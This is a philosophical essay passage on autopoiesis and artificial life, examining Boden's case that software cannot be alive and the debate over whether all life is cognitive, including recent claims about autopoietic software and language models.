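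Still, Maturana and Varela's qualifier was not a device for excluding software. Boden observes that the abstract definition of autopoiesis can apply to businesses and whole societies, which are not living organisms. Anyone who drops "in the physical space" has to accept that a company may be alive or find another way to exclude it. (Rennard thinks the qualified definition is still too broad, because it admits the circulating cells that form in a heated liquid. Dorin's treatment of whirlwinds suggests a reply: he counts a whirlwind as autopoietic but not as living, because its processes do not produce molecules.)

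Boden's argument therefore works best against the opponents she describes. Langton and Ray kept metabolism as a requirement for life and said that a plugged-in computer already meets it. She shows that the computer does so only in a sense too weak to interest a biologist. Against a functionalist who gives up metabolism altogether, she shows how much of our ordinary idea of life would be lost with it, but this does not establish her conclusion that strong A-Life is impossible.

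### Robots and exotic chemistry

Boden allows that a future robot could be alive if it were a self-regulating material system with its own chemistry. She says this chemistry need not use carbon, although carbon may be the only element versatile enough. She cites Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, who argued that any alien biochemistry would share certain features with ours. For example, its molecules would spread by diffusion instead of travelling along dedicated channels, and would fit together by shape instead of relying on precise placement.

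Boden refuses to call existing robots alive, even those that find their own way around and use real energy. In her view they do not even have bodies, since a body is something that a metabolism creates and maintains. She also denies that artificial parts in people are strictly alive, even if a pacemaker keeps its owner alive or an artificial hand comes to feel like part of the person.

A harder case is a machine that mined ore, smelted it into replacement parts and budgeted its power to keep itself in repair. It would meet Boden's definition of third-sense metabolism, because it would use energy to maintain its own body, and it would come close to the self-making factory used to illustrate autopoiesis. Yet in her 1999 abstract Boden excludes every robot that lacks a biochemistry, because she holds that metabolism needs energy exchanges of "some (necessary) complexity". She does not specify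 in the 1998 report how much complexity is necessary. She argues there for chemistry on the basis that organisms must synthesize new molecules, but a machine could replace a worn gear without synthesizing any.

### Claims about autopoietic software in 2026

In the mathematical paper *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (January 2026), Connor and Defant present a program called Minary as the first provably autopoietic building block for computing. A company named Autopoetic supported its development, and a patent is pending. A set of evaluators, each with its own fixed strengths and weaknesses, scores the same incoming signal. Minary compares each score with the group's average and stores part of the difference as a correction for next time.

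Take the simplest case, in which the signal has a single value *x*. Evaluator *i* has a fixed competence *Cᵢ* and a stored correction *Δᵢ*, and gives the score

*Rᵢ* = *x* − *Cᵢ* + *Δᵢ*

Minary then subtracts this score from the group's average. Writing averages with a bar, the difference is

*R̄* − *Rᵢ* = (*Cᵢ* − *C̄*) + (*Δ̄* − *Δᵢ*)

The signal *x* cancels out because every evaluator received the same one. Connor and Defant conclude that internal dynamics alone produce the corrections, and therefore that "the system produces itself."

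The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose five faulty thermometers hang in one room, and a program adjusts each towards the group's average. The room's temperature cancels out in the same way, but the thermometers have not produced themselves. Minary fails the closure condition because its corrections do not regenerate the evaluators or the update rule.

Connor and Defant anticipate a version of this objection. They reply that a program's components are its states, and that no program could be autopoietic if it had to produce its own code or hardware. But the 1974 model shows that an intermediate standard is possible. Its ring produces links, which form the membrane that keeps production going, without producing code or hardware.

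Minary also has no space in which a membrane could form. *First Steps towards Categorical Algebraic Artificial Chemistry* (2026) is more cautious about a similar lack in its own software. Its "Flask" construction lets abstract components react, but not in any space where they could maintain a boundary. The paper therefore says that Flask cannot produce autopoiesis in this sense, or even express the 1974 model.

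A program that met both conditions would not affect Boden's argument, since she already accepts Zeleny's simulation as autopoietic and denies only that it is alive. *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026) makes the stronger claim that no purely computational process can achieve the self-production Maturana and Varela describe, because an observer decides what counts as a computation. Boden does not need this premise, which many functionalists would reject. Her objection is that the electrical activity in a chip, which goes on whatever anyone calls it, does not build the chip.

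In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) judges that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come close to meeting the autopoietic definition of life. They already write code and data used to train and run language models, which Hintze considers a first step towards producing their own components. Each model also has a boundary of a kind, since it is a file on a machine, but unlike a cell it does not build that boundary itself.

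A model that writes training data is further from meeting the definition of autopoiesis than "close" suggests. The data usually contribute to a different, later model, as a Tierra program contributes to its offspring, and do not keep the first model going. A model that continually rewrote its own file would come nearer to the definition, but for Boden it would still not be alive as long as people made and repaired the machines that held the file.

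## The dispute over whether all life is cognitive, 2000 to 2026

Boden uses Maturana and Varela's definition of life to argue that software cannot be alive, but she rejects their further claim that to live is to know. In *Autopoiesis and Life* (2000), she objects that they conflate cognition with adaptation. A buttercup is adapted to its meadow much as a bison is adapted to its prairie. If adaptation were enough for cognition, buttercups would know things just as bison do, and the word "know" would no longer distinguish them.

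She draws on two earlier thinkers whose views show that one can tie mind closely to life and still deny that plants know anything. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each kind of animal lives in its own *Umwelt*, a world made up only of what it can sense and act on. Maturana and Varela also held that an organism's world depends on its own make-up, but von Uexküll did not attribute an *Umwelt* to plants. Aristotle held that all living things have a soul, but he gave plants only the powers of feeding, growing and reproducing, and reserved perception for animals.

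Boden separates two claims within the equation of life with cognition, that all life is cognitive and that cognition requires life. If only animals had minds, cognition would still require life, but most living things would not be cognitive. The buttercup example counts only against the claim that all life is cognitive.

The claim that cognition requires life has a consequence for machines, which Boden puts as a conditional:

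1. Suppose that cognition requires life.
2. Suppose also that strong A-Life is impossible, so that nothing existing only in a computer can be alive.
3. Then strong AI, the thesis that a program can literally have a mind, is impossible too.

The argument is valid. Boden had defended the second premise, but in 2000 she did not assert the first. She had said that the norns in the game *Creatures* literally learn, although they are not alive. This is a problem for the first premise, because anyone who counts that learning as cognition has to deny that cognition requires life.

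In *Life and Mind* (2009), Boden examined the first premise and was unconvinced. She found that people usually take it for granted, and the few philosophers who insist on it, mostly in the Continental tradition, do not justify it. One possible argument appeals to evolution. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is about something because of what natural selection favoured it for. For example, a signal in a frog's eye is about flies because earlier frogs that snapped at flies survived. If so, biological life may "make room" for mind. But Boden thought it unclear that life must involve evolution, and even if it must, someone would still have to show that mind needs life. Ray's Tierra programs also evolve, so a defender would have to explain why their history does not count.

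### A membrane that repairs itself

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart attacked the equation from another direction in 2004, with a mathematical model of something autopoietic that, they argued, has no cognition at all. Stewart had published a paper called *Cognition = Life* in 1996, so this was partly a change of mind. Khachouf, Poletti and Pagnoni (2013), in *The embodied transcendental*, describe the model as a virtual micelle, a tiny closed structure like those that soap molecules form in water. It works as follows:

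1. A simple chemical, A, passes through the membrane from outside. Inside, two molecules of A combine into one of B. The membrane's own molecules, C, catalyse this reaction.
2. Each C eventually decays into D, which drifts away and leaves a hole.
3. When a B touches the edge of a hole, it turns into a C and helps to fill it.

The micelle lasts if repair keeps pace with decay, but collapses if the holes become too large or too numerous. The model avoids one weakness of the 1974 simulation, which needed a catalyst that nothing in the system could make. Here the membrane catalyses the reactions that renew it.

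Bourgine and Stewart define a system as cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way that satisfies a viability constraint, a condition for staying in existence. The arrival of A could count as a sensory input, but the micelle takes no action in response, such as moving towards more A or changing its membrane to let more in. They conclude that the micelle is autopoietic but not cognitive.

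Holes in the micelle do not set off any special response, though a defender of Maturana might call filling them an action that keeps the micelle going. Molecules of B drift about whether or not there is a hole, and some happen to hit an edge. C catalyses the production of B, so a damaged membrane, which has fewer catalysts, makes repair material more slowly when it needs more, other things being equal. Khachouf and colleagues point instead to the lack of any receptor that would pick out the chemical the micelle needs.

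The definition also allows cognition without autopoiesis, as Bourgine says in a later course outline. Grey Walter's robot tortoises seem to be an example, since they returned to their charger when their battery was low. Bourgine and Stewart therefore reject both the claim that all autopoietic systems are cognitive and the claim that all cognitive systems are autopoietic, and so also reject the first premise of Boden's argument about machines. They link the two properties only in their account of life, which requires a system to have both.

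*Evolutionary simulations of autopoietic cells with cognition* (Matsufuji and Narikiyo, 2015) illustrates how easily cognition can turn back into adaptation. Matsufuji and Narikiyo took a looser definition of cognition from Bourgine and Stewart, the "management" of an organism's interactions with its environment, and set out to add cognition in this sense to simulated cells. They began with 100 cells whose chemical cycles turn raw material into membrane. One kind of membrane molecule takes in raw material five times as effectively as the ordinary kind, and another expels waste. Cells that make these molecules became more common.

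But a cell in this simulation acquires a better cycle only through random changes at division, and the program deletes cells that hold too much waste. No cell detects a shortage and changes its behavior in response. The population adapts by selection, and calling this cognition makes the conflation Boden complained of.

### Vesicles and metabolism

Michel Bitbol, a philosopher of science, and Luisi also addressed the question in *Autopoiesis with or without Cognition* (2004), drawing on experiments from Luisi's laboratory. The laboratory had made vesicles, tiny bubbles with a double-layered membrane of a soap-like molecule, S. The chemists supplied an oily precursor, S-S, which enters the membrane, where water splits it into molecules of S. These join the membrane and enlarge it. A larger membrane takes up more precursor, so the process speeds up, and eventually the vesicle divides into smaller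 ones. In another version of the experiment, the vesicles maintain themselves instead of multiplying.

Bitbol and Luisi accept these vesicles as autopoietic but deny that they are alive, because they have no metabolic network. A vesicle takes in a nearly finished component that somebody has supplied, whereas a bacterium selects among the molecules around it, breaks some down, builds others and expels the waste. Under Maturana and Varela's definition, however, the vesicles seem to count as alive, because they are autopoietic and their components are real molecules.

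Bitbol and Luisi consider this selective exchange the lowest level of cognition. They place an organism at a higher level when it changes its metabolism to deal with an unfamiliar molecule. They liken the two levels to Piaget's assimilation, which fits new material into an existing pattern, and accommodation, which alters the pattern. A bacterium assimilates the sugar it usually feeds on, and it accommodates if it starts to make different enzymes when another sugar replaces the first.

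Bitbol and Luisi agree with Boden that life requires metabolism, but they consider metabolism a kind of cognition and she does not. In their view, a buttercup has cognition because it metabolizes. They keep Maturana's view that all life is cognitive and deny only that all *autopoiesis* is cognitive.

### Why sugar might matter to a bacterium

Varela had meanwhile moved towards a richer idea of cognition. Varela (1997) still defined life without reference to particular materials, but he now emphasized that living systems bring forth significance. For example, the molecule sucrose is food only in relation to an organism that can use it.

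In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone cannot explain how things can go better or worse for a cell that is still alive. Maturana and Varela had made autopoiesis all or nothing, so it only separates a cell that survives from one that does not. If two bacteria are in water where the sugar is running out, one might swim on as before until it starves, while the other turns back when the sugar begins to fall. Both are autopoietic until they die, but only the second treats the decline as bad before it is fatal.

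Di Paolo calls the missing capacity adaptivity, the ability of a system to detect that it is drifting towards breakdown and act to prevent it. This differs from adaptation in the evolutionary sense. A cactus's spines are an adaptation, but they do not detect anything. An individual exercises adaptivity during its life, and adaptivity comes in degrees.

Di Paolo's proposal improves on Maturana's definition because it explains what the micelle and the vesicle lack. It does less to answer Boden, since a buttercup also has adaptivity and closes the pores in its leaves when water runs short. Boden could accept this and still say that the plant regulates its water without knowing anything.

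Evan Thompson, another leading enactivist, answered the two 2004 papers in *Mind in Life* (2007). According to Khachouf and colleagues, he suggested that the dispute may be about terminology. On a narrow definition of autopoiesis, a system can be autopoietic without being alive or cognitive. On a broader definition that requires a complex, self-organizing metabolic network, the micelle and the vesicle are only "proto-autopoietic", and autopoiesis can still be equated with life and cognition.

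Thompson keeps autopoiesis and cognition equivalent by adding to the definition of autopoiesis the feature whose absence led Bitbol and Luisi to separate the two. No vesicle could then be a counterexample, because a vesicle without cognition would not count as autopoietic. The 1974 ring, meant as a minimal case of autopoiesis, no longer qualifies either.

Thompson's own main thesis, which is weaker than equating life with mind, is that the organization distinctive of mind is an enriched version of the organization fundamental to life. Wheeler quotes his summary that "mind is life-like and life is mind-like". This thesis leaves room for a good deal of enrichment between plants and animals.

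In *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, Damiano and Luisi (2010) made cognition part of the definition of life. They define life's self-production as a process of cognitive coupling with the environment, and say that this was already implicit in Maturana and Varela's work. Six years earlier, Luisi had found self-production in vesicles that lacked cognition, which the new definition excludes from life. But the definition cannot persuade anyone who doubts that plants have cognition, because it assumes that they do.

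### Maturana without purposes

Maturana did not adopt Varela's view that things have significance for living systems, and Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue in *Living Systems* that his position on this point was stronger than the enactivists'. They start from a premise that both sides accept, that an animal's sensing and moving depend on each other and so form a closed loop through the environment. Thompson infers that such a loop produces a self with a point of view, for which some things are good and others bad. His example is a bacterium that tumbles until it finds more sugar and then swims towards it.

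Villalobos and Ward reply that a closed loop has no direction because, unlike an arrow, it does not begin anywhere or point at anything. An observer may describe the bacterium as aiming at the sugar, but could also start the description at any other point in the loop. If the bacterium really is directed at the sugar, something other than the loop must make it so.

Thompson also relies on the fact that a bacterium interacts with only some parts of its surroundings. The same is true of a candle flame, which needs oxygen to burn but not nitrogen or argon, yet nobody concludes that the flame seeks or values oxygen.

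Self-determination cannot distinguish cells from machines either. Thompson contrasts a cell, which follows its own rules, with a bank machine, which people control from outside. But for Maturana, the structure of every physical system determines how it changes. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers a change, but the recorder's mechanism determines what that change is.

Villalobos and Ward are right that closure and selective interaction do not amount to purpose, and they do not claim to have ruled out every other defence of enactivism. They mention adaptivity but set it aside, and their candle example does not refute it. A flame that is running out of oxygen does nothing to get more, whereas the bacterium changes its swimming. But a thermostat also makes corrections, so adaptivity alone does not establish purpose. An enactivist can add that the bacterium, unlike the thermostat, makes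 the body that its corrections preserve. That difference is real, but someone who shares Maturana's outlook can accept it and describe the whole process without saying that anything matters to the bacterium.

In defending Maturana, Villalobos and Ward say that he removed purpose, value and point of view from cognition. If they are right, what he called cognition is close to what Boden called adaptation, and he and Boden disagree less about what buttercups do than about whether to call it cognition.

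### Organizational closure in 2026

The view that all life is cognitive still has supporters. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, August 2026) traces the idea of closure from mathematical logic through cybernetics to theories of life. It defines organizational closure as a circle of efficient causes, meaning the things that do the making, as enzymes do in a cell. In a living thing, these causes continuously produce one another and the conditions the whole needs to exist.

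In their reconstruction, the autopoietic argument is that life is mind because the same closed organization of material production gives rise to both. This does not follow, because one cause can have two different effects. The sun, for example, both warms stones and makes grass grow. The conclusion would follow if the closed organization *were* both life and cognition, rather than giving rise to them, but that is the point in dispute.

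Rubin and colleagues apply their account to large language models. They grant that recent models have loops of a kind. A model can adjust to earlier parts of a conversation, use tools and respond to the results, store memories, and acquire stable tendencies from training on human feedback. But people supply the objectives, training, computers and energy, and the loops do not rebuild these. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the models lack organizational closure and therefore cannot make sense of anything for themselves.

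The first half of that conclusion is sound, and Boden would have agreed that such a system is not alive. The second half depends on the premise that she did not assert in 2000 and found poorly supported in 2009. Rubin and colleagues cite neurobiological models of language to support the view that meaning depends on biological organization. But if "making sense" means what a self-producing organism does, a language model lacks it by definition, and its absence is not evidence about whether the model understands a sentence.

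Rubin and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can fully capture organizational closure. The computable version of Rosen's loop that Mossio, Longo and Stewart published in 2009 seems to be a counterexample. Rubin and colleagues reply that it fails if every computation has to stop after finitely many steps, and they cite the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can answer for all programs. But ordinary computers run operating systems that are not meant to stop. The halting problem limits what one can predict about programs in general, but it does not prevent a computer from running a particular endless loop. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions on computability provisional.

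### How much depends on the word

We can separate the disagreement about words from the disagreement about facts by applying each definition to the same two things, the self-repairing membrane and a buttercup that closes its pores in dry weather.

| Account | What cognition takes | Membrane | Buttercup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturana | Acting in ways that bear on one's own maintenance | Yes | Yes |
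| Bourgine and Stewart | Sensory input that triggers action to stay viable | No | Yes |
| Bitbol and Luisi | A metabolism that selects from the surroundings | No | Yes |
| Di Paolo | Self-production, plus detecting and countering a drift towards breakdown | No | Yes |
| Boden | More than adaptation | No | No |

Nobody in the table disputes how the membrane repairs itself or what the buttercup's pores do. Only Maturana counts the membrane as cognitive, because he sets the lowest requirements for cognition, and only Boden denies that the buttercup is cognitive, because she sets the highest. More botanical evidence would do little to settle the dispute. The snow buttercup turns its flowers to follow the sun, for example, but Boden already grants that plants are well adapted.

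Maturana's use of "cognitive" is consistent and can be useful. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* uses "cognitive domain" as a technical term for the interactions a system can undergo without losing its organization, and aims to characterize a glider's domain completely. A mathematician can do this without supposing that the glider knows anything. The usage causes problems when someone takes the term in its ordinary sense and concludes that bacteria and buttercups have a small degree of the cognition that people have.

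Other parts of the dispute depend on facts. Di Paolo's definition makes all life cognitive only if every living thing regulates itself, which biologists can investigate. Some bacteria that live inside insect cells, where conditions are steady, have lost many of the genes that their free-living relatives use for regulation. If one had lost all regulation and still metabolized, it would be cognitive by Bitbol and Luisi's minimum standard but not by Di Paolo's. An enactivist would then have to say either that the bacterium is not alive or that something can live without cognition.
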